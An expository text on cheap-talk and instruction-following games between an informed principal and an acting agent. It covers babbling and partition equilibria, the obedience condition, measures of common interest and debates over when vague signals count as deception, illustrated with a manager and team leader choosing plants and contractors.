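# Cheap talk and instruction-following when a principal and an agent share only some interests

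## The game: an informed principal, an agent who acts, and messages that cannot be checked

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that does not itself affect the sender's payoff, binds neither side and cannot be verified by the listener. Suppose a manager knows from confidential market data how strong demand will be, and tells a team leader how large a plant to build. He hasn't seen the data, but he builds the plant. She may prefer large plants for their prestige, while he may prefer small ones because they finish on time. They will want the same plant in some markets but not in others, so he has to decide how much to rely on her instruction.

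Game theorists model this situation with two players. In what follows, the *principal* (the manager) sends a message, and the *agent* (the team leader) receives it and acts. The *state* is the fact that matters to both but that only the principal observes, here the strength of demand.

### The order of play

1. Chance picks the state. Both sides know the odds, and these odds are the agent's prior belief.
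2. The principal observes the state and sends a message.
3. The agent hears the message, revises its belief about the state and chooses an action.
4. Both sides collect payoffs, which depend on the state and the action.

To illustrate the third step with made-up numbers, suppose demand is equally likely to be weak or strong. A weak market supports a plant costing 2 million euros, and a strong market supports one costing 6 million. The team leader's loss is the square of the difference between the cost of the plant he builds and the cost the market supports. His best choice is therefore the average of the two costs, weighted by the probability he assigns to each market. If he learns nothing more about demand, he builds a plant costing 4 million.

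Now suppose he knows that the manager says "build big" in every strong market and in half of the weak ones. Out of 100 projects, she says it for all 50 with strong demand and for 25 of the 50 with weak demand. When he hears "build big", he should therefore use Bayes' rule to put the chance of strong demand at 50 in 75, or two thirds, and he builds for about 4.67 million. If he hears "build small", he knows that demand is weak and builds for 2 million. The result is the same whether she phrases the message as an order ("build big") or as a report ("demand is strong"), as long as she uses the words in the same states.

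### What makes talk cheap

Farrell (1987), writing about firms considering entry into the same market, described cheap talk as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable, as did Farrell and Rabin's survey, *Cheap Talk* (1996). In the model, talk is costless because the payoffs, u_P(a, θ) for the principal and u_A(a, θ) for the agent, depend on the action a and the state θ but not on the message m. It is nonbinding because the agent can take the same actions whatever the principal says. It is nonverifiable because the principal can send any message in any state, so no message proves anything about the state.

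Cheap talk has no *direct* effect on payoffs, but it can affect them indirectly because a listener who responds to it will act differently. People sometimes conclude that such messages can't matter, which Farrell and Rabin call a verbal confusion. A misinformed listener makes mistakes that may hurt the speaker too, and this shared interest in avoiding mistakes is the speaker's only incentive to tell the truth.

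Unlike cheap talk, some signals are credible because they take more effort for some senders than for others. In Michael Spence's model of education, a worker knows her own ability but an employer doesn't, and studying is easier for abler workers. A demanding enough degree separates them from the rest, who would not find it worth the effort. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that talk would achieve nothing in the same labour market, because every worker wants the higher wage and would say whatever earns it.

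With verifiable disclosure, the informed party can withhold information but can't lie. Sobel's example is a pianist, who can prove by playing that she has at least a certain level of skill but can't prove that she has no more. Suppose the manager always wants a bigger plant and can open her data file to the team leader. If demand is at its highest, she opens the file, since no other impression would get her a bigger plant. A manager with the next-best data then has reason to open hers too, or the team leader would lump her with everyone below. The same reasoning applies at each lower level, so he comes to treat a closed file as bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom found this result, which requires both sides to agree on which news is good. When the informed party always wants more, verifiable disclosure reveals the whole truth without wasted effort, costly signals reveal it with wasted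 effort, and cheap talk reveals nothing.

A binding order changes the game itself. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, remarked that "talk can be cheap when moves are not", and he counted enforceable threats and promises as moves. If the manager can dock the team leader's pay for building the wrong size, her order changes what each size is worth to him. Real workplaces mix all of these kinds of message. Kartik (2003) observes in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* that communication usually runs through several channels, and misrepresentation is not free in all of them. Pure cheap talk is the limiting case in which it is free.

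### Equilibrium, and why babbling is always possible

How far the team leader should believe the manager depends on how she talks, and how she should talk depends on what he will do with her words. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each of them, that are best responses to each other. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes an equilibrium as a complete prediction of what everyone will do in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. If people believed a prediction without this property, somebody would gain by departing from it, and the prediction would fail.

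Games with messages call for a version that also keeps track of beliefs, *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. Write μ(θ) for the prior probability of state θ, σ(m | θ) for the probability that the principal sends message m in that state, α(m) for the agent's response and β(θ | m) for its belief after hearing m. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides on cheap talk, gives three conditions:

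- In every state θ, the principal sends only messages that make u_P(α(m), θ) as large as any message could.
- After every message m, the agent's response maximises its expected payoff given the belief β(θ | m).
- For every message that the principal does send, beliefs follow Bayes' rule: β(θ | m) = σ(m | θ)μ(θ) / Σ σ(m | θ′)μ(θ′), where the sum runs over all states θ′.

One equilibrium is easy to build. Let a₀ be the agent's best action under its prior. The principal sends the same message in every state, and the agent chooses a₀ whatever it hears. The message is uninformative, so the agent's posterior under Bayes' rule equals its prior, and a₀ is still the best response. Bayes' rule is undefined for messages that the principal never sends (it would divide zero by zero), so the agent can keep its prior there too. The principal can't do better by sending a different message, because the agent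 would still choose a₀, so all three conditions hold.

This is the *babbling equilibrium*, the benchmark of no communication. The construction requires only that a₀ exist. In some games it doesn't. For example, an agent who wants the largest plant costing strictly less than 10 million euros has no best action, since it could always spend slightly more and stay under the limit. A best action always exists when the list of actions is finite. The argument doesn't depend on the players' interests, so, as Sobel stresses, communication can fail completely even between players who want exactly the same thing.

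Babbling is seldom the only equilibrium. In the plant example, suppose the manager wants 1⅓ million more than the market supports, in every market, and her loss is again the square of the distance from her ideal. In one equilibrium she babbles, and the team leader ignores her and builds for 4 million. In another she tells the truth, because her ideal in a weak market is 3⅓ million, which is closer to the 2 million she gets by being honest than to the 6 million she would get by lying. The half-honest habit from the example above is also an equilibrium. It gives her a choice between 2 million and 4⅔ million in a weak market, and she is willing to say either thing because her ideal is exactly midway between them. The team leader's average loss is 4 when the manager babbles, about 2.67 when she is half honest, and zero when she is truthful. These equilibria have the same payoff functions and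 prior, and differ only in what each side expects of the other.

### Identical interests and opposed ones

When both sides want the same action in every state, full revelation is an equilibrium. The principal reports the state, the agent does what is best in it, and a lie could only make the agent do something the principal likes less. The exact requirement is weaker than identical interests. If the agent has a single best action in each state, Wolitzky's condition is that the principal never prefers the action the agent would take in another state. The manager who wants 1⅓ million extra meets this condition because her only available lie would overshoot what she wants. If she wanted 3 million extra, she would lie in weak markets.

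Farrell and Rabin illustrate the case where interests align with a company, Rayco, that must give a recruit, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows her ability, and Rayco thinks it equally likely to be high or low. In the demanding job, a high-ability Sally gets 2 and Rayco gets 1; in the undemanding job, a low-ability Sally gets 1 and Rayco gets 3; a mismatch gives both nothing. If Sally truthfully reports her ability and Rayco believes her, she averages 1.5 and Rayco averages 2. If Rayco ignores her, it always offers the undemanding job, and their averages fall to 0.5 and 1.5.

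This no longer works if the demanding job pays better, so that Sally gets 2 from it even when her ability is low. She and Rayco still agree completely when her ability is high, but she now wants to claim high ability in either case, so nothing she says can move Rayco from the undemanding job. Sally loses most when her ability is high, because she has good news and cannot convey it. Agreement in some states is therefore not enough; what the principal wants the agent to do must also vary with the state.

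At the other extreme, every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other, and every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling. The agent gets at least its babbling payoff, V, in any equilibrium because it could ignore the messages and play a₀. The principal could choose its messages at random, independently of the state. The agent's responses would then also be independent of the state, so they couldn't give it more than V. Since the principal has this option and gains exactly what the agent loses, the agent's equilibrium payoff can't exceed V either.

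The result depends on one player's gain equalling the other's loss. Wolitzky warns that it does not extend to players who merely rank the actions in opposite order, and Schelling had noted in a footnote that such players may have room to cooperate once chance enters their choices. In a constructed example, the agent can build in the east, build in the west or split the budget. The principal's favourite site is always the agent's least favourite, and splitting comes second for both. The four states below are equally likely, and each cell gives the principal's payoff and then the agent's.

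| State | Build east | Build west | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent favours east, splitting works well | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Agent favours east, splitting works badly | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Agent favours west, splitting works well | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Agent favours west, splitting works badly | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |

In every row the two rankings are opposites, and under babbling each side expects 0.5. Yet the principal can truthfully say whether splitting works well without saying anything about the sites. The agent then splits if the principal says it works well, and otherwise tosses a coin between east and west, which is worth 0.5 to each side, more than a bad split. Neither player wants to deviate from this, and both average 0.65.

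### The ground between

Schelling treated pure conflict and pure common interest as the two limiting cases of a larger class, which he named *mixed-motive* games. He illustrated the range with Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty on separate trains, each choosing whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins when they part and Moriarty wins when they meet, the game is pure conflict. If both win by meeting anywhere, it is pure coordination. If both win only by meeting, but they prefer different stations, it is mixed. Schelling mostly asked how players come to expect the same thing of each other. He also recognized the problem of private information, and wrote that each side in a bargain needs to convey what it values with some truth but can also gain by deceiving the other.

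According to Wolitzky, thinking about these intermediate cases prompted Crawford and Sobel to write *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), on which most later work builds. In their model, a better-informed party sends a possibly noisy signal to another, whose action determines the welfare of both, and the informed party ends up reporting only the interval in which the state lies. Green and Stokey had independently arrived at a similar game in *A Two-Person Game of Information Transmission*, a discussion paper from March 1980 that a journal published only in 2007. They had in mind organisations in which one member gathers information, another decides, and the two may disagree about the value of outcomes and even about the prior odds. Green explained the motive in separate work on decision procedures. Organisations often divide the work this way, and the people who gather information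 have no reason to distort what they saw as long as everyone shares the same values, but often people's values differ.

### Who counts as the principal

In this work the informed party, such as Sally, typically advises, and the other party, such as Rayco, has the authority to decide. Crawford and Sobel call the two *sender* and *receiver*, which avoids any suggestion of rank, but many economists call the decision-maker the principal and the informed adviser the agent. The usage here is the reverse, because the informed party gives the instructions. Sally is therefore the principal, and Rayco, her employer, is the agent.

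The swap doesn't change the mathematics, since the three equilibrium conditions don't depend on rank, but it does affect what the parties can do when talk fails. A minister who doubts an expert can let the expert decide within limits fixed in advance. Wolitzky notes that such delegation makes more outcomes attainable than talk does, because the minister no longer has to find each decision worth taking after hearing the advice. The manager with the market data already has formal authority but doesn't control the work, so her remedies are to pay the team leader to obey, overrule him or take the job away from him, as top-down models of the firm allow. Her closest equivalent to delegation is a promise by the team leader to build whatever she says, which he must be able to keep even in the markets where he would rather not.

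## When an instruction is worth following

Without such a promise, the team leader follows the manager's instruction only if doing so looks best to him after he hears it. Suppose he needs a contractor. Either firm A or firm B is right for his project, with equal probability, and he may also hire nobody. With probability p, the manager wants the firm that is right for him. Otherwise she wants the other one, perhaps because she owes its owner a favour. Both know p, but only the manager knows which firm is right and which one she wants.

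He gains g if he hires the right firm and loses l if he hires the wrong one. She gains 1 if he hires the firm she wants and loses 1 if he hires the other. Both get 0 if he hires nobody.

### The odds at which following pays

Suppose she always names the firm she wants. She says "hire A" when A is right and they agree, which has probability p/2, and when B is right and they disagree, which has probability (1 − p)/2. When he hears "hire A", then, A is right with probability p. Following earns him pg − (1 − p)l on average, which is at least as good as hiring nobody when

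p ≥ l/(g + l).

He could also do the opposite and hire the firm she didn't name, which earns (1 − p)g − pl. This is worse than following whenever p is above one half. If a mistake loses at least as much as a success gains, the threshold l/(g + l) is already one half or more, so meeting it is enough. If a mistake loses less, p must still reach one half for following to be the better choice. With g = 4 and l = 1, the threshold is 0.2, but at p = 0.3 following earns 0.5 and doing the opposite earns 2.5.

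With g = 1 and l = 4, the threshold is 0.8. The table shows his average payoff from each option if she keeps naming the firm she wants.

| p | Follow | Hire nobody | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.1 | −3.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

At p = 0.9 he follows her instruction, she gets the firm she wants, and neither has a reason to change. At p = 0.7 her instruction raises his probability that A is right from 0.5 to 0.7, but that isn't enough to act on, so he hires nobody. She has no reason to stop telling him what she wants, since he hires nobody whatever she says.

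Below p = 0.2 she can't even do that. He would treat "hire A" as good evidence for B and hire B, so she would do better to name the firm she doesn't want. Once he expects this, he infers that she wants the firm she didn't name, and he hires the one she named. She then has a reason to go back to naming the firm she wants, so neither the plain code nor the reversed one is an equilibrium.

He hires A only if he is at least 80 per cent sure that A is the right choice. She would say any words that got A hired whenever she wanted A, and in those cases A is right only with probability p. So if p is below 0.8, he hires nobody in every equilibrium. Adding "and this time we agree" doesn't help, because she would also say it when they disagreed. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies this problem of trusting someone whose motives are uncertain, and concludes that only actions can communicate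 reliability, which takes repeated dealings.

### The obedience condition

The same reasoning works for any number of states and actions. Let μ(θ) be the prior probability of state θ, as before, and let σ(a | θ) now be the probability that the principal says "do a" in that state. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard *obedience condition*, which in the present notation is

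Σ μ(θ) σ(a | θ) [u_A(a, θ) − u_A(a′, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all states θ, and the inequality must hold for every instruction a and every alternative action a′. Each state counts in proportion to how likely it is and how often the instruction comes in it. Dividing by the total probability of the instruction turns the sum into the agent's expected gain, under Bayes' rule, from doing a rather than a′. For "hire A" against hiring nobody, the condition is (p/2)g − ((1 − p)/2)l ≥ 0, which is the threshold again.

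Lin and colleagues use the condition for a sender who has committed to a signalling rule in advance. A principal using cheap talk has made no such commitment, so in equilibrium she must also be willing to give each instruction when the time comes. At p = 0.1, this requirement rules out the reversed code, in which she says "hire A" when she wants B. The agent would obey that instruction, but she wouldn't keep giving it, because he would hire the candidate she doesn't want.

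### Orders and reports

So far the manager has been giving orders, but she could instead have reported facts ("A is right for your project"). Wolitzky shows that the two are interchangeable in equilibrium, so reports don't need a different kind of scrutiny. In any equilibrium, with messages of any kind, we can replace each message with the name of the action that follows it. The principal then says "do a" wherever she used to say something that led to a.

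The agent is still willing to do a when told to. If only one message used to lead to a, the agent's belief on hearing "do a" is the same as before. If several did, its new belief is a weighted average of the old ones, and a is best under the average because it was best under each of them. The principal is still willing to give the instruction because she can bring about the same actions as before and no others. If she sends an unexpected message, the agent treats it like one of the usual instructions. Where the agent used to choose at random between actions, the instruction has to specify the probabilities.

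In the half-honest plant example, where the manager reported strong demand in every strong market and half of the weak ones, the report "demand is strong" becomes the instruction "build for 4.67 million". To turn an instruction into a report, the principal replaces it with a description of the states in which she gives it.

If the manager says "hire A" and "A is right for your project" on the same occasions, the team leader should react to both in the same way, even though the first is always an honest statement of what she wants and the second is false in a share 1 − p of the cases. Requiring her to give facts instead of orders would not protect him unless he could check the facts. A detailed report may still help him with other decisions, since "hire A" leaves out everything that doesn't affect the choice of contractor.

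### What influence requires

Sobel distinguishes three effects that talk can have. It is *informative* if it changes the agent's beliefs, *influential* if it changes what the agent does, and *payoff-relevant* if it changes what the players can expect to earn. The manager's talk is only informative at p = 0.7, but it has all three effects at p = 0.9.

Talk can influence the agent only if, in some state, the two sides agree on how to rank two of the agent's responses. Suppose one message leads to response r and another to r′. The agent chooses r after the first message, so it must like r at least as much as r′ in at least one of the states in which the principal sends that message. In that state the principal chose the first message over the second, so she also likes r at least as much as r′. By the same argument, the principal must send the second message in some state in which both like r′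 at least as much as r.

Sobel also requires that the principal's own preferences vary with the state. Sally's no longer did once the demanding job always gave her a higher payoff.

The first requirement becomes stricter when there are only two actions. Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025), in *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, assume that nobody is ever indifferent between the two actions and that neither action is best for the agent in every state. They prove that talk can be influential only if both sides prefer one action in some state and both prefer the other action in another state. If they agree in every state, an influential equilibrium always exists. If they agree in only some states, whether one exists depends on the payoffs and how likely each state is. The contractor problem without the option of hiring nobody is of this last kind, since the manager and the team leader sometimes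 agree on A and sometimes on B. In that version, the team leader follows her only if p is at least one half.

With three actions, talk can influence the agent's choice even when the players rank the actions in opposite order in every state, as in the earlier example of the two sites. Kamada and Siththaranjan prove that in any equilibrium where this happens, the principal uses each message in at least two states and the agent sometimes chooses at random.

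Full revelation requires much more than influence does. The principal must never prefer the action that the agent would take in another state, which is the test from the previous section. The manager fails this test at every p below 1, because when she and the agent disagree, she would rather he believed that the other firm is right. So even when he follows her instructions, he learns what she wants but not whether they agree.

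### A principal who always wants the same thing

Now suppose the manager wants firm A hired whatever the facts are. The team leader would then learn nothing from what she says, for the same reason as with Sally. Wolitzky notes that a principal whose preferences don't depend on the facts can inform the agent only if she is exactly indifferent between all the messages she sends.

He illustrates this with an example by Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid that resembles the contractor problem. The agent gains ⅓ from hiring the right firm and loses 1 from hiring the wrong one, so he hires a firm only if he is at least 75% sure it is the right one. Whichever firm is right, the principal earns 2 if the agent hires B, 1 if he hires A and 0 if he hires nobody. When B is right, she says "B". When A is right, she says "A" with probability ⅔ and "B" with probability ⅓.

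If he hears "A", he knows that A is right and hires it, and she earns 1. If he hears "B", B is right with probability 1/(1 + ⅓) = ¾. He is then willing to choose at random, and he hires B half the time, so she again earns 1 on average and has no reason to prefer either message. Without talk, he would hire nobody and she would earn nothing.

This indifference is easier to achieve when the principal knows about more than one thing. Wolitzky gives an example by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which the principal is a seller with two goods and the agent is a buyer who will take at most one. The seller earns 1 from selling either good. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the seller knows the two values. The buyer also has an alternative use for the money. Its value is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the buyer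 knows it.

The buyer can believe this seller when she says which good is better. He can't believe her if she says that both are excellent, because she always wants a sale. The better of two such goods is worth ⅔ on average, so the buyer takes the recommended good with probability ⅔, up from ½ without advice. The seller doesn't care which good she sells, and her chance of a sale is the same whichever she recommends, so she has no reason to lie about which is better.

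Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that this works very generally. Their theorem covers a state with at least two dimensions, an agent whose best action is the average of the states it thinks possible, and a principal whose payoff varies smoothly with the action and doesn't depend on the state. In two dimensions the proof goes as follows:

1. Draw a straight line through some point inside the set of possible states. The principal says on which side of the line the state lies, and the agent responds with the average state on that side.
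2. If she is indifferent between the two responses, she can be honest, and the proof is finished.
3. If she prefers the response to one side, rotate the line about the point by half a turn. This brings back the same line with the two sides swapped, so her preference has reversed.
4. Her preference changed continuously during the turn, so at some angle she was indifferent. That line gives an informative equilibrium.

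The same scheme can work when the seller is biased. Suppose everyone knows that she earns 10 per cent more on the second good. She can recommend the second good unless the first is better by more than about 0.1. The buyer allows for this and follows a recommendation of the first good with probability 0.70, but of the second with probability of only about 0.64. Both recommendations then earn her about 0.70, so she is still willing to be honest.

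A secret bias is harder to deal with. If the seller's margins vary a little from day to day and only she knows them, she will recommend whichever good pays her more that day, regardless of its value to the buyer. Wolitzky raises this doubt about the whole class of equilibria. In these equilibria, the principal chooses her words according to a state she doesn't care about, so even a slight private preference might determine her words instead.

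### Measuring common interest

These examples show that talk can stay informative despite substantial conflict of interest, but not how often it does. To study how often, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) generated random games in *Communication and Common Interest*. Each game had three equally likely states, three messages and three actions, and its 18 payoffs were random whole numbers from 0 to 99.

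The main measure of common interest in Martínez and Godfrey-Smith's *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (2015) is C, which compares how the two players rank the actions. Three actions make three pairs, and D is the number of pairs that the players rank in opposite order, averaged over the three states. C is then 1 − D/3. In one of their examples, the players disagree on two pairs in the first state, none in the second and two in the third, so D is 4/3 and C is 5/9. C can take ten values, from 0 when the rankings are opposite in every state to 1 when they always coincide.

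The 2013 study sampled 1,500 games at each of ten values of C. Software searched each game for an equilibrium in which the agent's action was statistically dependent on the state. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose at every step from C = 0 to C = 1. The search method can miss equilibria, so the true shares may be higher.

Even at C = 1, talk is useless in some games because the same action is best in every state, so the agent can take it without being told anything. With random payoffs, this happens in about one game in nine. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith later simulated how populations of senders and receivers evolve, 165 of their 1,500 games with C = 1 never led to communication, and those were exactly the games in which one action was best in every state.

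The effect of common interest also depends on how much each player's ranking of actions changes from state to state. When the principal wanted nearly the same action in every state, informative equilibria were more common at middling levels of C than at slightly higher or lower levels. At middling levels, the agent still wants to vary its action, and the two can reach a compromise.

Informative equilibria were very rare at C = 0. The random sampling for both papers produced 24 games with C = 0 that had one. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez built a simplified example to show how such games work. Each cell gives the principal's payoff, then the agent's.

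| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 5 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| Second | 2, 4 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 |
| Third | 2, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

The principal sends one message in the first state and another in the third, and in the second state she tosses a coin to choose between them. After the first message, the agent takes action 1. Action 3 would be better for it in the first state, but the state may be the second, where action 3 is worth nothing to it. After the other message, all three actions are worth 2 to the agent on average, and it takes action 2 two times in three and action 3 otherwise. The principal can't gain by changing her messages in any state.

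The agent's action therefore depends on the state, yet the principal averages 3 and the agent 3⅓, the same as if the agent always took action 1. In Sobel's terms, the talk is influential but not payoff-relevant. It is also fragile, because the agent could ignore the messages without lowering its payoff.

In the first state of this game, both players get 5 from their second choice and only 6 from their favourite. C doesn't capture this common interest because it uses only the order of the payoffs. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez therefore tried a second measure, which adds an imaginary fourth action that gives each player the average of that player's other payoffs in the state, and counts disagreements about that action too. The new measure predicted informative equilibria about as well as C. They also found games that scored zero on the new measure and still had an informative equilibrium, but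 they make no such claim for games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

The rising trend is better evidence than the shares themselves, because random payoffs are a poor guide to how often real managers and team leaders agree. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez acknowledge that they gave no weight to whether their games were biologically plausible.

### When the instructed action is never the best one

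A partial conflict of interest can lead the principal to keep her instructions vague. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) discusses a game from the philosopher Brian Skyrms with three equally likely states. The principal's payoff again comes first.

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Second | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
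| Third | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In the equilibrium they describe, the principal says "do 3" in the first two states and "do 2" in the third. When the agent hears "do 3", it knows that the state is the first or the second, with equal odds. Action 3 gives it 8 for certain, while actions 1 and 2 each give it 10 or nothing, for an average of 5. So it obeys, although another action would have been better in either state. An agent should obey when the instructed action is best on average across the states in which it hears the instruction, so it can be right to follow an instruction that it would always reject if it knew the state.

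Shea and colleagues explain that the principal has an incentive not to separate the first two states, because the agent would then take its own favourite action in each and leave her with a payoff of 2. Full revelation is also an equilibrium of this game. If the agent expects a precise report, the principal can't get action 3 by lying, since the agent never takes that action when it thinks it knows the state, so she does best to tell the truth. Moving from vague to precise reports lowers her average payoff from 10 to about 4.67 and raises the agent's from about 8.67 to 10.

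Skyrms regards the vague equilibrium as deception, partly because the message "do 3", when sent in the first state, raises the agent's probability for the second state from ⅓ to ½. Shea and colleagues disagree and call it strategic withholding. The message implies that the state is the first or the second, which is always true, and the agent always earns more than the 6.67 it could average without messages. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, also argues that Skyrms's theory classifies some fully cooperative uses of signals as deceptive.

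For Shea and colleagues, deception requires a message with false content that leads the agent to act in a way that benefits the principal and harms the agent. They take a message's content to be the states in which the response to it leaves both sides better off than they would be without talk. By this standard, the manager sometimes deceives the team leader. At p = 0.9, both gain from "hire A" only when A is right, so the message means that A is right, and in one case in ten she sends it when B is right. He should still follow her, because the honest instructions gain him 0.9 on average and the deceptive ones lose him 0.4.

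## How precise a message can be when interests differ by a fixed amount

The manager could hardly be vague about a choice between two contractors. Plant size, however, is a matter of degree, so she can tell the team leader a lot or a little about demand, and he has to decide how much detail he can believe. Crawford and Sobel worked this out for a principal who always wants somewhat more than the agent does, and their best-known example requires only school algebra.

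Let the state θ be the size of plant that the market supports. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, where one unit is 10 million euros, and every value is equally likely. The team leader wants to build exactly θ. The manager wants θ + b, where the *bias* b is a positive number that both of them know. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual plant and their ideal one:

u_A(a, θ) = −(a − θ)² and u_P(a, θ) = −(a − θ − b)².

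The principal and the agent both want a bigger plant in a stronger market. If b is 0.05, the amounts they prefer differ by at most half a million euros, in a range of 10 million.

### Why she can't just tell him the state

If he believed every figure she gave him, she would report θ + b and get the plant she wants. He could learn to subtract b from her figures, but then she would add 2b, and a larger correction would lead to a larger exaggeration. Changing the code doesn't help either, because whenever her messages reveal the state exactly, she does better to send the message for a state b higher.

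When markets could only be weak or strong, the manager could be honest because her only available lie overshot what she wanted. Wolitzky shows how this reason for honesty disappears as the states move closer together. With states at 0, ¼, ½ and ¾ and a bias of 3/16, honesty in state 0 leads to an action 3/16 from the principal's ideal, while claiming ¼ leads to one only 1/16 away. On an evenly spaced grid, full honesty is possible only if the bias is at most half the gap between neighbouring states. When the state can take any value, there is no gap, so any positive bias rules out full honesty.

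### From messages to intervals

Some states must therefore share a message. Of any two plants that her messages can bring about, she prefers the larger when her ideal, θ + b, is above the midpoint between them, and so when θ is above some cut-off. The states in which she asks for the smaller plant therefore all lie below those in which she asks for the larger, so her messages divide the range of states into intervals. This is a *partition equilibrium*, in which the principal reveals only the interval that contains the state.

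Any two plants must also be at least 2b apart, so only a limited number fit between 0 and 1. At the cut-off state for two adjacent plants, her ideal is exactly midway between them. The smaller plant is the average of states below the cut-off, so it is at least b below her ideal, and the larger plant must be equally far above it.

Call the boundaries θ₀ = 0, θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to θ_N = 1. When the team leader learns that the state is between θ_{i−1} and θ_i, he builds the midpoint of that interval. If the state is exactly θ_i, the manager must be indifferent between the plants on either side. Otherwise she would also prefer one of them in states just across the boundary, and would send the wrong message there. Her ideal must therefore be halfway between the two plants:

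θ_i + b = ½ [(θ_{i−1} + θ_i)/2 + (θ_i + θ_{i+1})/2].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

θ_{i+1} − θ_i = (θ_i − θ_{i−1}) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. Indifference at the boundaries rules out every lie, including one that skips several intervals, as *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) notes in its proof of the same rule. In any state, she likes the plant for her own interval at least as much as the plants for the neighbouring intervals, and plants beyond those are even further from her ideal.

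### How many intervals fit

If the lowest interval has length ℓ, the N intervals have lengths ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on, and these must add up to 1:

Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, so ℓ = 1/N − 2b(N − 1).

An equilibrium with N intervals exists exactly when ℓ is positive. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) puts this as a limit on the bias, b < 1/(2N(N − 1)). Two intervals require a bias below ¼, three require one below 1/12 and four require one below 1/24. Solving for N instead gives the largest number of intervals,

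N(b) = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, use this formula as a yardstick for language models, with biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The table includes those four and adds some others.

| Bias b | Largest number of intervals | Shortest interval | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
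| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013 | 0.653 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.533 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 |
| 0.005 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.0001 | 71 | 0.00008 | 0.028 |

Once b reaches ¼, only babbling is left, even though the two still agree that stronger markets call for bigger plants. Suppose the manager used just two messages, "weak" and "not weak", and kept "weak" for markets very close to 0. The team leader would respond to "weak" with a plant of almost 0 and to "not weak" with one of about ½. With a bias of more than ¼, the manager would want a plant closer to ½ than to 0 even in the weakest market, so she would never say "weak". At exactly ¼, she would be willing to say it only in state 0, which has probability zero.

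Even a small bias can make messages much less precise. In the last row, the manager wants only 1,000 euros more than the team leader, but her top message covers a range of about 281,000 euros. Dilmé gives an approximation for small b in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (2022). When the principal uses as many intervals as she can, the squared length of the interval around a state θ is about 8bθ. Halving the length of the intervals therefore requires cutting the bias to a quarter. Dilmé also identifies some biases for which the boundaries are especially simple. For b = 0.005, they are the squares 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and so on up to 0.81 and 1.

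The manager's old bias of 1⅓ million is about 0.133 on this scale. Now that the market can support anything up to 10 million, she can use at most two messages, one for markets that support less than about 2.33 million and one for larger markets.

### The case b = 0.05

Each interval must now be 0.2 longer than the one below. With three intervals, the lowest has length ⅓ − 0.2 = 0.133. A fourth won't fit, because the lowest would need a length of ¼ − 0.3 = −0.05.

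| The market supports | Length of interval | Plant he builds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

At the lower boundary, the manager's ideal is 0.133 + 0.05 = 0.183, which is 0.117 from each of the two nearest plants. At the upper boundary, her ideal is 0.517, which is 0.217 from the plants of 0.300 and 0.733. The middle message, phrased as an instruction, is "build for 3 million".

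Another equilibrium has two intervals, which meet at 0.4, and he builds a plant of either 0.2 or 0.7. In the babbling equilibrium, he always builds 0.5. The equilibrium with three intervals gives both of them the lowest expected loss, but the derivation does not imply that they will play it.

She couldn't divide the range into equal thirds because she would sometimes misreport which third the market was in. He would build 0.167, 0.5 or 0.833, depending on her report. Suppose the market supports 0.3, in the lowest third. She wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0.167, so she would say the market was in the middle third. He would realize that "middle" also covered some weaker markets, so he would build less than 0.5 when he heard it.

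The manager doesn't exaggerate because the next message up leads to a plant that is too big even for her. If the intervals were equal, the plants on either side of a boundary would be equally far from the boundary state, and the larger one would be closer to what she wants. The upper interval must therefore be long enough for its midpoint to overshoot and cancel this advantage. The interval above the next boundary must be longer still. Messages therefore become vaguer in the direction the principal favours, and the weakest markets get the most precise ones. That makes some sense, since a manager who likes big plants has little reason to pretend that demand is poor.

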